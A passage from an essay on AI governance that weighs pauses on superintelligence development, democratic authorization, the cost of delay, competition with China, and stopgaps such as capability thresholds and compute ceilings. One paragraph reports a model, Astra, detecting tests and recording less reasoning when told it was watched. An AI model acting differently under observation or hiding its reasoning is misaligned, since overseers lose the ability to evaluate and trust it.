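But a halt without a deadline may last a long time, as the European halt on modified crops did. An expiry date could prevent this, but it would let opponents of regulation win by stalling until the halt ran out. It doesn't guarantee an end either, since Congress keeps renewing the Dickey-Wicker amendment on embryo research. Some people would not mind a permanent halt, and thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it.

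### Whether governments have already decided

A defender of present policy could say that elected governments have authorized AI development by leaving it legal. President Trump dismissed September's warnings as exaggerated, and his adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Voters who disagree can replace the members of Congress. Democracies treat most new products this way, and requiring prior permission for everything would stop a great deal of harmless work.

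Congress's silence is a poor guide to what the public wants, however, because Congress can fail to act even when most members want a law. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Voters can usually correct a government's mistake at the next election, but they may not be able to do so with superintelligence. This is the best reason to require an explicit decision for superintelligence and not for ordinary software.

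### What delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die for each year of delay. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, replies that a limit on more powerful models would leave today's models in use, and that scientists have barely begun to exploit them. That reduces the harm from delay but doesn't remove it, since some cures may need a more powerful model.

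The downside of delay also depends on China. Amodei argues that democratic countries can't slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers. If that lead is under two years, the United States could not halt development long enough for even the fastest inquiry and statute unless China halted too. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes and that there are other ways to slow China.

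China could be slow to agree. Its foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition", Eunews reports. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, as Amodei noted in November. The time a treaty would take can't be estimated from nuclear history, because the Baruch Plan failed and the much narrower treaty of 1968 came more than two decades later.

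### Restraints while deliberation continues

Legislators could pass an emergency statute first and hold the inquiry while it was in force, instead of halting AI for several years or leaving it alone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's suggestion that companies also set voluntary standards together, because "passing laws can take time". Britain's voluntary licensing of embryo research worked well, but the scientists, unlike AI companies, were not competing for billions of dollars. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

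Congress might impose some legal duties quickly. Wiblin thinks up to 90 senators might support the most popular measures, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft before training stronger ones. That would be enough to override a veto in the Senate. He is less sure about compulsory incident reports and kill switches.

Legislators could also write rules that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Rodriguez compares this to making a builder prove that a skyscraper is safe before adding more floors. The delay would last only as long as the company needs to prove that it can control the model, so legislators wouldn't have to guess its length in advance. Settling the conditions beforehand also answers part of the worry about halts that never end.

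It is hard to know when a model has reached the threshold or become safe. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. An unsafe model could pass such a test. The rule may also take effect too late, because by then the model exists and hackers could steal it.

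A ceiling on the computing power that a company may use to train one model would apply earlier. It becomes less effective as developers learn to get more capability from less computing power, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in early 2025. But officials could enforce it without judging whether any particular model is safe. Congress could therefore impose a ceiling within months, set a date for raising it, and ask an inquiry to work out which capability tests should replace it.
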